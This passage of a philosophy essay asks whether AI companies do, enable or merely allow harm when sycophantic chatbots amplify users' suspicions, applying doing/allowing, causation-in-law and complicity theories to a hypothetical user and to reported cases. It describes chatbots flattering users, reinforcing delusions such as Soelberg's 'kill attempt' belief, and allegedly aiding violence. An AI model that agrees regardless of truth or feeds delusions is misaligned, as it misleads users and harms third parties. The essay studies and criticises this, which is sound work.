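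Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, finds the general approach promising but both conditions underdeveloped. To apply the first, we have to know which fact about someone's behaviour is relevant, and what makes it a fact about doing something rather than not doing something. In the case of the letter demanding repayment, for example, there is a relevant action if the relevant fact is that the chatbot wrote the letter, but not if it is that the chatbot never questioned whether Neil took anything.

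Her other objection matters more for chatbots. Barry and Øverland explain a complete process in terms of energy that passes between things or that someone releases. But a registrar can marry a couple by pronouncing them married, and a legislature can change people's lives by enacting a law. These acts seem to be parts of complete processes even though energy has little to do with how they work. Barry and Øverland deliberately left such cases aside, but every conversation is such a case. Someone who assures a forager that a death cap is safe to eat seems to do her harm, much as if he had served it to her, but hardly anyone could do harm by speaking if only physical processes counted.

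Woollard would therefore require only an intact sequence of some kind, so a chatbot's words could do harm. But it is still an open question whether the sequence stays intact when it runs through Martin's own choice to hit his brother.

### Is enabling as bad as doing?

A company might welcome the label "enabling" because it sounds milder than "doing". Whether it is milder depends on a dispute about removing barriers.

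Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), imagined someone jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put in place. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills her, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he seems merely to let her die. McMahan concluded that removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing the harm, rather than doing it, only if the person who removes the barrier also provided it, and the barrier either needs his continuing effort or has not yet begun to work.

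Martin's doubts are a barrier that protects Neil. The chatbot didn't provide them, so by McMahan's test it does harm if it talks Martin out of them. Suppose instead that the chatbot suggested on the first evening that the money might have gone on repairs, then quietly dropped the point in week five after Martin got cross. It would have withdrawn only its own help, which looks more like allowing harm. If it then told Martin he had been right all along, it would be doing more than withdrawing help.

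Samuel Rickless argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, other things being equal. He considers a case in which an enemy removes the net that would have saved a jumper, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. In his view, a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would merely be letting the jumper die. If Rickless is right, a chatbot that only removes a user's doubts is morally equivalent to one that fails to correct him.

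Malice can't explain every case, though. Woollard imagines a man who needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. She thinks he may take the net from under the jumper if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the jumper. His motive is the same in both cases, so she concludes that the difference depends on who owns the net. She makes the same point with a car that is shielding Victor from a boulder. Bob, who has a snake bite and needs to drive to hospital, may take the car if it is his own, but not if it is Victor's. In her view, Bob does harm if he takes Victor's car and enables harm if he takes his own, and she treats enabling harm as a form of allowing it.

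Barry replied in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019) that Bob enables harm in both cases, but violates Victor's property rights in only one. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing should help us reach moral judgements, so we shouldn't have to settle who owns what before drawing the distinction. Ownership is also a poor guide to Martin's case, because Neil's safety depends on Martin's doubts, which are neither Neil's property nor the chatbot's.

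Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that they are not. One of its arguments concerns people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Someone who walks below a boulder because a rock is holding it back has a special complaint against whoever removes the rock. Neil is arguably in a similar position. He might see no need to explain the withdrawals because he reasonably expects anyone Martin confides in to ask what they were for. If Martin confides mainly in a chatbot that always agrees with him, Neil is relying on a safeguard that isn't there. But a chatbot that merely fails to provide this safeguard hasn't removed it, so the argument applies most strongly to a chatbot that weakens doubts Martin already had.

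Barry separates enabling from allowing because enablers usually "give rise to cost". If John had been absent in Remove, Tom would have been fine, whereas in Stayback the cart would have hit him anyway. By this test, if Neil would have kept his jaw intact without the chatbot, the chatbot is more like someone who does harm than like a bystander. This is probably the most useful argument here because it doesn't depend on whether words transmit energy or whose doubt it was, though it does depend on what would have happened otherwise.

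Some philosophers doubt that any of these categories can matter so much. On the last page of his article, McMahan found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the line between doing and allowing probably isn't a deep feature of the world, and that the growing complexity of these accounts is a warning sign. A sceptic can still blame a company for amplification based on how much harm it risked and what it knew, without deciding whether it caused, enabled or allowed the harm.

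### Why "enable" sounds right

People may find it natural to say that a chatbot "enabled" a user like Martin because of how we choose causal words. In *Representing Causation* (2007), the psychologist Phillip Wolff proposed that we choose them by picturing forces. The choice depends on whether the thing acted on already tended towards the result, whether the outside force matched that tendency, and whether the result occurred.

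*For Want of a Nail* (Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht, 2010) gives the example "High winds caused the tree to fall." We say "cause" here because the tree had no tendency to fall, the wind worked against it, and it fell. We say "enable" or "allow" when the thing already tended toward the result and the outside force went along with it, as when a tailwind helps a boat to a buoy it was already heading for. Wolff tested this model by asking people to describe computer animations, such as one of fans blowing a boat across a pool. Their word choices matched the model closely. He also extended it to social situations, where the force might be an intention or peer pressure.

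The model seems to fit amplification when the result in question is Martin's belief that Neil was a thief. Martin already leaned towards that belief and the chatbot pushed him the same way, so it enabled the belief. The answer may be different for Neil's broken jaw. Martin tended to suspect Neil, but as far as we know he had no tendency to attack him. If the chatbot pushed him towards violence that he wasn't inclined to, it caused the injury. The choice of result would therefore matter in a legal dispute, where the company's lawyers would naturally focus on the belief and Neil's lawyers on the injury.

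Force also comes in degrees, which the word "enable" doesn't capture. Wolff and colleagues assume that people picture the direction of forces fairly accurately but not their size. One chatbot might mildly agree with Martin once, while another drives him from 10% to 99% certainty. Both push him the way he was already leaning, so we could say that both "enabled" him.

In ordinary speech, even removing a barrier can count as causing the result. Wolff and colleagues describe a man who pushes away the jack holding up a car. They say he caused the car to fall, although he only removed the force that was stopping it. His action looks a lot like John's in Remove.

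Forces may not fully explain causal judgements either. Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, found that they could not explain people's causal judgements about colliding objects without considering what people thought would have happened otherwise. If that holds for conversations, two people could read the same chat log and disagree about whether the chatbot caused the punch because they disagree about what Martin would have done without it.

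### Three experiments with the carts

Barry and colleagues tested whether ordinary people recognise enabling as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people recruited online in the United States. Each person read just one version of one cart case, with 30 people per version. In the culpable version, John knows that Tom will get hurt and could easily avoid it. In the innocent version, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

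In the first experiment, people chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", and the second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell below gives the culpable version first, then the innocent version.

| Case | Chose "doing" over "allowing" | Chose "enabling" from all three | Agreement that John should compensate Tom |
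|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Interpose | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Remove | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Stayback | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

In the first experiment, people's answers on Interpose and Remove fell between those on Push and Stayback. In the second, "enabling" was the most common answer for both cases, though in the culpable version of Remove only one more person chose it than chose "doing".

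One result of the second experiment fits poorly with the three-way distinction. When John innocently pushed the cart into Tom, 53% of people said that he had enabled harm and only 33% that he had done it. Barry and Øverland regard Push as a clear case of doing harm, whatever John knew. Many participants may have used "enabling" as a polite word for contributing without being at fault. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that people see enabling as a distinct kind of causal connection. Someone who says a chatbot "merely enabled" a killing may likewise have already decided that the company wasn't to blame.

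The third experiment is the most useful for thinking about companies. When John was culpable, people thought he owed Tom about as much for enabling the harm as for doing it, and significantly more than for allowing it. When he was innocent, they treated enabling like allowing, and pushing the cart was the only case in which most of them thought he should pay. John's knowledge shifted the ratings by about 3.4 points for Interpose and Remove, but only 1.3 for Push.

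If people judge companies the same way, the difference between doing and enabling harm matters a great deal for a company that couldn't have known its chatbot was reinforcing dangerous suspicions, but hardly at all for one that knew and could easily have changed it. The defense "we only enabled it" would therefore help most in the earliest cases, and less as a company learned more.

That assumption is far from certain. John is one man who acts on the spot, while a company makes decisions about training months before a conversation it never sees. The carts also have no will of their own. The experiment measured only views about compensation, which people might demand from someone they don't blame. Because the culpable John both knew of the danger and could easily avoid causing it, we can't tell how much each factor affected those views.

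### Martin's five chatbots

The table below applies the accounts to the five versions of Martin's chatbot. It assumes that Martin would not have hit Neil without the chatbot, and that words can be part of a complete causal process. Wolff's column concerns Martin's beliefs rather than the punch.

| What the chatbot does | Foot | Barry and Øverland | Wolff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces | Doing, because it starts the sequence | Doing | Causes the belief |
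| Repeats | Doing, if the suspicion would otherwise have faded | Doing, if the summaries fed the suspicion | Enables the belief |
| Raises confidence | Doing if it sustains the suspicion, allowing if it only removes doubts | Enabling, if it only removes doubts | Enables the belief |
| Extends | Doing, because it starts a new stage | Doing for the false theory, enabling for the advice | Causes the new beliefs and enables the old one |
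| Leaves unchallenged | Allowing, if only its silence matters | Allowing for the silence, enabling for the letter | Neither word fits, because silence adds no force |

The chatbots that most plausibly do harm are those that introduce or extend a belief. On Foot's reasoning, a chatbot that extends a belief counts because someone who sustains a sequence starts a new stage of it. Martin had no theory about Neil's wife until the chatbot supplied one. If he had hit her instead, it would be odd to say that the chatbot had merely enabled a suspicion he already had.

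The advice to confront Neil alone, by contrast, resembles Interpose, because it keeps away the people who might have held Martin back. It also gives Martin a plan, and Barry regards knowingly supplying the means of harm as a particularly problematic way of enabling it. His example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them on his own people. But suggesting a private talk between brothers is not much like supplying a weapon, and it is hard to say that a chatbot does anything knowingly.

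The chatbot that writes the letter has the best defence, but only if it never encouraged the suspicion. Suppose it told Martin in week one that Neil was almost certainly guilty, and in week six it wrote the letter without comment. Its silence in week six would resemble that of someone who poisons a teapot and doesn't warn the person about to drink from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Jason Hanna that such silence is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. If the poisoner can either warn her one victim or save five strangers from drowning, she should warn the victim, though someone who had poisoned nobody should save the five. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink.

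The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a sycophantic model, learns that the model is harming some users and leaves it running. The company can't claim to be only failing to help, because it is failing to stop harm it started. It is less clear how the categories apply to the original release. Woollard has argued in later work that how they apply to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society has yet to establish.

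### Pushing a cart that is already rolling

None of the four carts is a good model of amplification in its most worrying form. A better one would be a cart that is already creeping downhill when John gives it a shove. The verdict on John depends on what the cart would have done by itself:

- If it would have stopped short of Tom, John kept the sequence going, and on Foot's account he did harm.
- If it would have reached Tom slowly and bruised him, but with the shove it breaks his leg, John did the extra harm.
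- If it would have broken Tom's leg anyway, John's shove made no difference, though he still helped to cause the injury.

The cart was already moving, but John does more than remove an obstacle in each of these cases. So the fact that a user already had an idea does not mean that amplifying it can only enable harm.

In the exchange about the vodka bottle, ChatGPT seems to have actively reinforced Soelberg's suspicion. He had voiced doubts about it and might have dropped it, at least for that evening, if ChatGPT hadn't vouched for it. We don't know that he would have, but if so, ChatGPT sustained his suspicion on Foot's account, rather than merely allowing his illness to take its course. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots' earlier messages strongly influence their later ones, which makes it more plausible that chatbots sustain delusions in general but doesn't prove that ChatGPT sustained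 Soelberg's.

"Enabling" is still the right word in some cases. If a user is already certain and determined, and asks only for an address or a well-phrased letter, the chatbot gives him a means to act without changing his belief. Under the definition of amplification, this still counts if it makes him more likely to act on the belief. Amplification therefore includes both doing and enabling harm, so a general claim that companies "do" or "merely enable" the harm that follows will be wrong about many conversations.

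### If the user would have acted anyway

Companies can also argue that the user would have done the same thing without the chatbot. Philosophers have good reasons to reject this as a complete defence. In one example, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died either way, but Sassan obviously killed him. Woollard concludes that people can do harm even when they make no difference to whether it happens.

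In a case Barry discusses, ten people acting independently dump waste in a river and fatally poison Sally downstream. The waste from any five would have been enough to kill her, so none of the ten individually made a difference. Barry thinks each is still responsible, and that it would be absurd to let all ten off because there were five more than necessary.

Barry does accept that the reason not to contribute is weaker when contributing makes no difference. If Susan, one of the ten, knows that Sally will die regardless, she may dump her waste to save two other people, but she may not if her waste would determine whether Sally dies. She can't excuse herself by saying that the town dump was inconvenient. Even if she was justified in dumping the waste to save her job, Barry thinks she would still owe Sally compensation.

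For Martin, "he would have done it anyway" could mean several things. Perhaps a friend would have encouraged him if the chatbot hadn't. The friend is then like Baxter, and the chatbot still did the encouraging. Perhaps a friend and the chatbot both encouraged him, and either would have been enough. They are then like the people at the river. Or perhaps Martin had made up his mind before the first evening and ignored the replies. In that case the chatbot contributed nothing to Neil's injury, however badly it behaved, just as someone who dumps waste in a different river contributes nothing to Sally's death. Only this last version clears the chatbot of causal responsibility. To establish it, a company would have to show that the replies had no effect on Martin, not just that he was already angry.

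Susan's partial excuse also depends on her knowing that she makes no difference. A company chooses how agreeable its chatbot will be for millions of people at once. Some of them would act on their suspicions whatever the chatbot said, but the company can't tell in advance which ones.

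## The user's own choice and the user's own blame

A cart can't decide to stop, but Martin could have turned round and driven home. A company facing a claim from Neil would probably start there. Its argument would go like this:

1. The suspicion of Neil was Martin's own.
2. The decision to hit him was Martin's own too.
3. A free and informed act by one person breaks the causal chain between the resulting harm and whatever anyone else did earlier.
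4. So the company did not cause Neil's injury.

The first premise matters less than it seems to. If Martin's act was free and informed, then under the third premise the company would not be to blame even if the chatbot had introduced the suspicion. If it wasn't, the argument fails no matter who had the idea first. The argument therefore depends mostly on what "free and informed" means and whether such an act really clears the company of blame.

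### Hart and Honoré's rule

The third premise comes from the law. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule strictly. *Causing trouble* (2007) describes the case, in which a man named Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque chose to inject himself and knew what he was doing. They also overruled an earlier decision against someone who had held a belt tight round a drug user's arm during the injection.

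The Lords recognised exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, as well as for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Their list, which appears in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), doesn't include encouragement. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Lords quoted, wrote that he might urge you to do something and make it far more likely that you would, but he would not cause it as a stove causes a kettle to boil. On this view, even six weeks of encouragement from a chatbot wouldn't cause the punch. The law deals with people who encourage crimes separately, as accomplices.

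According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defended the rule by appealing to our sense of who we are. If results belonged equally to everyone who made them possible, a student's exam pass would be as much her doctor's as her own. The rule also seems to match ordinary thinking. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support the importance Hart and Honoré gave to choice.

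But the exam example shows only that the pass is mainly the student's achievement. Her teacher still helped her pass and may deserve some credit. Similarly, Martin could be mainly responsible for the punch while the company is partly responsible too.

### Three users

Suppose first that Martin is well, and that he had decided to confront Neil before he opened the chatbot and used it only to write his letter. The argument is then about as strong as it can be. The only obvious gap is that the punch may not count as "deliberate" if he drove over meaning to talk and lashed out when Neil laughed at him.

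The legal standard for a free choice is low, though. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, points out that it is odd to treat a heroin addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice, when philosophers use addicts as standard examples of the opposite. If Bosque was free by this standard, so is nearly every healthy chatbot user. Such a low standard makes the rule easier for a company to use but a poorer guide to blame.

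Now suppose Martin is still well, but six weeks of agreement from the chatbot have taken him from a vague suspicion to near certainty. His choice may not have been informed, because he didn't know the chatbot would have agreed with almost anything he said.

A recent English murder case depended on a similar ignorance. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old who changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died after taking whisky and a sedative. Prosecutors argued that his decision to drink was uninformed because he didn't know that Field wanted him dead. The judges in the first appeal agreed, and compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

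In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, which he often did, and there was no evidence that he drank because he expected Field to look after him. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, holding that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether Farquhar's decision broke the chain of causation (Scottish Legal News, *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*). Field now faces a retrial.

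On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a hidden fact about one's companion doesn't automatically make a choice uninformed. Martin is more like the swimmer than Farquhar was, because he relied on the chatbot's assurances when he decided. But the swimmer misjudged the danger of swimming, whereas Martin knew what a punch could do to Neil's jaw. He was wrong only about whether Neil was a thief, and the punch would have violated Neil's rights even if he had been one.

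The argument would be much weaker if Martin had reported Neil to the police instead. Reporting him would have been reasonable if Neil had been stealing, so the false belief would account for nearly everything wrong with doing so. Amplification undermines a user's choice most when the act would have been justified if the belief had been true.

Someone of sound mind can also make a choice that isn't free. Eloise Parry died after taking DNP, a toxic chemical that a man had sold her as a slimming aid. According to the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the Court of Appeal quashed his first conviction because of how the judge had told the jury to approach her choice. A company therefore can't show that a user chose freely just by showing that the user had no mental illness. Still, flattery is a gentle kind of pressure, and it would be a stretch to say it left Martin no choice.

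The philosopher Joel Feinberg handled such cases better by treating them as a matter of degree. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes his view, if a trivial remark sets someone off, his own character explains most of what he does. If he needed a very strong push to do something he would almost certainly have resisted otherwise, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed him. Six weeks of nightly agreement is a strong push if Martin is a mild man, and a weaker one if he has hit Neil before.

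Finally, suppose that Martin is in psychosis and can't tell his fears from facts. The argument then fails, because Hart and Honoré's rule doesn't cover people in that condition. Neil would still have to show that the replies contributed to his injury and that the company was at fault or otherwise liable. A diagnosis wouldn't settle Martin's state of mind, since people with psychotic illnesses make many free and informed choices.

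### Why foreseeing the act weakens the defence

Suppose a locksmith fits a faulty lock and a burglar gets in. The burglar acted freely and knew what he was doing, but that hardly excuses the locksmith, because people buy locks to keep burglars out.

Feinberg turned this thought into the principle that the more predictable someone's act is, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not the act is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* offers the rationale that foreseeable results are among our reasons not to do something. If a company can foresee that users will attack people over suspicions its chatbot has strengthened, it has a reason to change the chatbot, even though the attacks will be voluntary.

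Courts sometimes reason this way even about very deliberate choices. In one English case, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. His injuries left him in constant pain, and he later obtained euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and had considered the decision carefully. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to a jury, which had to decide whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable when she attacked him. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

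But she had meant to ruin his life, and courts are more willing to hold people responsible for consequences they intended. An AI company doesn't want its users to attack anyone, so the case against it has to depend on what it could foresee.

Responsibility is in dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on guns and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, is suing OpenAI and said the company "knew this would happen". OpenAI denied wrongdoing, and its spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has since asked a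 federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Joshi and OpenAI could both be right about what OpenAI knew, because a company can know that some of its users will turn violent without knowing which ones. The locksmith doesn't know who the burglar will be either, and that doesn't excuse him. But people pay locksmiths specifically to keep burglars out, and we would need a further argument to show that a chatbot company owes the public a similar duty.

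The importance of foresight suggests that "breaking the chain" is about more than causes. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada dropped the term "legal causation" from negligence law, preferring "remoteness". According to *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026), the judges agreed that the old term was confusing. Whether one event led to another is a causal question, but whether the connection is strong enough for liability is a value judgement. If the judges are right, the company's third premise already contains a judgement about who should answer for the harm, and the company has to defend that judgement rather than present it as a fact about causes.

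### Blame for believing

Besides throwing a punch, Martin came to believe something terrible about his brother on thin evidence, and he may be to blame for that too. One objection is that nobody chooses what to believe. Martin couldn't make himself believe on the spot that Neil was honest, even if someone offered him a thousand pounds to do it.

He could control what he did about the belief, though. He could have rung the roofer, asked Neil for the invoices, or opened a new chat and argued Neil's side. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy but talks himself into sincerely believing it is. He sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

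How much we should check a belief depends on what we are about to do because of it. Martin could grumble to himself about Neil on a hunch, but he should at least have asked what the withdrawals were for before accusing Neil in front of the family.

His reason for trusting the chatbot matters too. He was avoiding the truth if he stopped phoning a friend because the friend kept bringing up the roof, and turned to the chatbot because it didn't. If he thought the chatbot was a neutral adviser, his mistake was more innocent, and it can lead even an ideal reasoner into a spiral. Many users are probably somewhere in between. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the endorsing chatbot more, so they may seek out flattery without recognising it. Soelberg asked ChatGPT to tell him if he was crazy, which counts in his favour, although it had been agreeing with him for months.

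Martin had the best chance to check his suspicion on the first evening, when he was only 10% sure, but little seemed to depend on it then. By week six a great deal depended on it, but he no longer saw anything to check. So blaming him for his final certainty largely means blaming him for small lapses weeks earlier, of a kind most people commit all the time. Blaming him for the punch is much easier, because it would have been wrong even if Neil had stolen all the money.

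### How delusion excuses

A delusion can excuse someone in two ways. It can leave him unable to respond to evidence, so that it makes no sense to blame him for failing to check his beliefs. It can also change what he thinks he is doing. If a man attacks an innocent person because he believes he is fighting off a murderer, he hasn't chosen to attack someone innocent.

English judges relied on the second idea in 1843, when they answered questions about the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who had killed a civil servant while deluded. They said courts should judge a person who is deluded but otherwise sane as if his delusion were true. Someone who kills because he thinks his victim is trying to kill him would go free, but someone who kills in revenge for imagined financial harm would not.

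By that standard, a deluded Martin who hits Neil over the money has no excuse. Soelberg might have had one if he thought his mother was about to kill him, but nobody knows what he believed when he attacked her. The rule is harsh because it assumes a deluded person can otherwise reason and control himself normally. A man who hasn't slept for a week and thinks his whole family is plotting against him may deserve little blame even if he acts in revenge.

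The content of a delusion, which a chatbot can change, therefore affects how much blame the user deserves. When ChatGPT told Soelberg that his vodka bottle was consistent with a "kill attempt", it supported the kind of belief that makes violence look like self-defence. If a chatbot turns a fear of theft into a fear of murder, the user may be more likely to attack someone but less blameworthy for doing so.

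Illness is a weaker excuse for someone who knowingly brought it on. If a man stops taking his medication knowing that he becomes violent without it, we can blame him for stopping, even if he can't control what follows. We could also blame a user who carries on after his doctor warns him that nightly chats are feeding his delusions, unless he had already lost the capacity to judge by the time of the warning.

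### The user asked for agreement

A company might add that Martin asked for agreement and the chatbot gave it to him, and that people can't complain about something they consented to.

It isn't obvious that a user has consented to being told he is right regardless of the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that consent in health care typically has to be informed and free of coercion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he is right about his brother has asked for an opinion, without agreeing to hear yes whatever the facts are. A user who tells the chatbot to take his side for the evening comes much closer to consenting, and a barrister who asks for the strongest case against a witness does want a one-sided answer.

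But even if Martin's consent were perfect, it couldn't cover Neil. Consenting means giving up a claim of your own. A boxer can give up his claim not to be hit, but not his brother's. Martin's request might defeat his own complaint that the chatbot misled him, but it has no effect on Neil's claim not to be hurt. According to her estate, Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a plan to help her murder him, as reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If that is true, nothing she asked for could have counted as his consent.

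This doesn't prove that the company wronged Neil. Carmakers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and we accept it because cars are useful and the makers take precautions. A company could defend an agreeable chatbot for the same reasons. Martin's enjoyment would count as one of the chatbot's benefits, though it seems small compared with a broken jaw.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

We naturally assume that any blame we put on the company reduces Martin's. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a philosophical tradition that supports this assumption. In that tradition, an act controlled by one person's will can't also be another person's doing, so we have to choose between them.

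Ordinary cases suggest that one person's guilt need not reduce another's. If a woman hires a hitman to kill her husband, her guilt doesn't lessen the hitman's. The law also often holds more than one party responsible. An employer can be liable along with an employee for the employee's wrong, and in most legal contexts someone who caused only part of a harm can be held responsible for all of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a doctor's negligent treatment kills the victim of a stabbing, the attacker and the doctor may both have caused the death.

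The total amount of blame also varies from case to case. If Martin is mentally healthy and attacks Neil after encouragement from a chatbot that the company knew was dangerous, he and the company both deserve a lot of blame. If Martin is psychotic and the company could not have foreseen the danger, perhaps nobody deserves any.

The idea of a trade-off is partly right, because a single fact can count against one party and in favour of the other. If the chatbot wore down Martin's judgement over six weeks, that is a reason to blame the company more and Martin somewhat less. But Martin is less to blame because he had less control over what he did, not because the company is more to blame. If it then emerged that executives had known about the danger for a year and ignored it, they would be more to blame than we had thought, but Martin would be no less to blame than before.

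A more practical objection is that users may take criticism of the company as permission to stop blaming themselves. Some probably will, which is a reason to state the user's blame clearly. But excusing the company wouldn't make anyone's judgement of the user more accurate.

Compensation works differently from blame. Neil's hospital bill is a fixed sum, so whatever the company pays towards it, Martin doesn't have to. A court that divides the bill between them needs shares that add up to the whole, and it is easy to assume, wrongly, that shares of blame must do the same.

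## Encouragement and complicity

If Martin had confided in a friend called Dave instead of a chatbot, and Dave had spent six weeks urging him to hit Neil, an English court would probably hold that Martin alone caused the injury, because he chose to throw the punch. It could still convict Dave of the assault as Martin's accomplice. Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by helping or encouraging it. The idea suits amplification because it can cover encouragement that the wrongdoer didn't need, and a man who brings his own plan to a chatbot might well have carried it out without encouragement.

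But Dave knew what Martin was planning and wanted Neil hurt. A chatbot may be unable to want anything, and the company behind it has probably never heard of Neil.

### Does encouragement have to work?

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that someone can be an accomplice without affecting the crime. He discusses a New Zealander named Larkin, who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, Larkin stood outside as a lookout without telling them. The appeal court found he had arrived too late to help with the burglary. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had been on time, he would have been an accomplice even though the burglars didn't know he was there and never needed his warning.

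Kutz takes a similar view of encouragement. The speaker has to intend it and the wrongdoer has to hear it, so shouting "shoot him!" at a deaf man doesn't count. But the encouragement doesn't have to change what the wrongdoer does. The speaker is complicit even if the wrongdoer had already made up his mind, or thinks so little of the speaker that the encouragement puts him off. Kutz points out that we can rarely tell afterwards what tipped someone's decision. He thinks we forbid encouraging crimes because encouragement generally tends to make them more likely, but we don't have to prove that it had an effect in each case.

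The case behind Kutz's article resembles amplification. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the US government wrote memos that gave legal cover to the abusive interrogation of prisoners. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memos, and some may have happened before the lawyers wrote them. Officials had already chosen a policy, and the lawyers mostly gave them the reassurance they wanted. Kutz still considers the lawyers morally tainted by the torture.

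John Gardner, by contrast, argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that wrongdoers and their accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices do so through the wrongdoers. On this view, encouragement that has no effect on the wrongdoer is a failed attempt to encourage him. It may be wrong, but it is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder.

But Gardner doesn't excuse accomplices just because the wrongdoer could have managed without them. He compares them to an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner thinks the dealer can use his rivals' sales to excuse his own only if he made the sale in order to prevent theirs. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't excuse its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would also have agreed with Martin. It would have to show that it released an agreeable chatbot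 to keep people away from worse ones.

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish takes a middle position. Kutz quotes him as requiring only that the accomplice's act "could have contributed" to what the wrongdoer did. A lookout who wasn't needed would pass this test, but a man shouting at someone who can't hear him would not.

This dispute has limited bearing on amplification. By definition, a chatbot amplifies a belief only if its replies affect the user, so replies that the user ignores do not count. If Martin hits Neil because of a belief the chatbot amplified, its replies made the kind of contribution Gardner requires, even if Martin would have hit Neil anyway.

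Intention is a bigger problem. Kutz doesn't require the accomplice's act to have any effect, so he relies on her state of mind to connect her to the crime. She must intend her act and direct it at what the other person is doing. This makes his theory the hardest to apply to a machine, or to a company that wishes Neil no harm.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a more flexible account in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, which doesn't require an accomplice to share the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article applying their account to fertility medicine, a person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or is at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong.

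Above this threshold, complicity comes in degrees. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for the accomplice's blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and how much she knew.
- B is how bad the main wrong is.
- C is her contribution, which is larger if it was essential, close to the harm, hard to reverse or part of the planning.
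- S is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

The first half of the formula reflects Gardner's concern with contribution, and the second half reflects Kutz's concern with intention. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1 and give the attack on Neil a badness of 0.5. Dave acts freely and knows everything (R = 1), contributes little because Martin is already furious (C = 0.2), and badly wants Neil hurt (S = 0.8). His blame is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. A company whose chatbot contributed a lot (C = 0.6), but which had only a vague idea of the danger (R = 0.1) and no wish to see Neil hurt (S = 0), has a blame of 0.03. If the company later learns how its chatbot affects people like Martin and changes nothing, R might rise to 0.9, and its blame for the next such attack would be 0.27.

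These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. Oddly, the badness of the wrong appears only in the first half of the formula, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for S already allows for this. The formula is still useful for seeing which factors matter. A company can be to blame without having a bad purpose, and its blame rises with its knowledge. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but has an R of zero and is not to blame.

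### Jaswant Singh Chail and his chatbot

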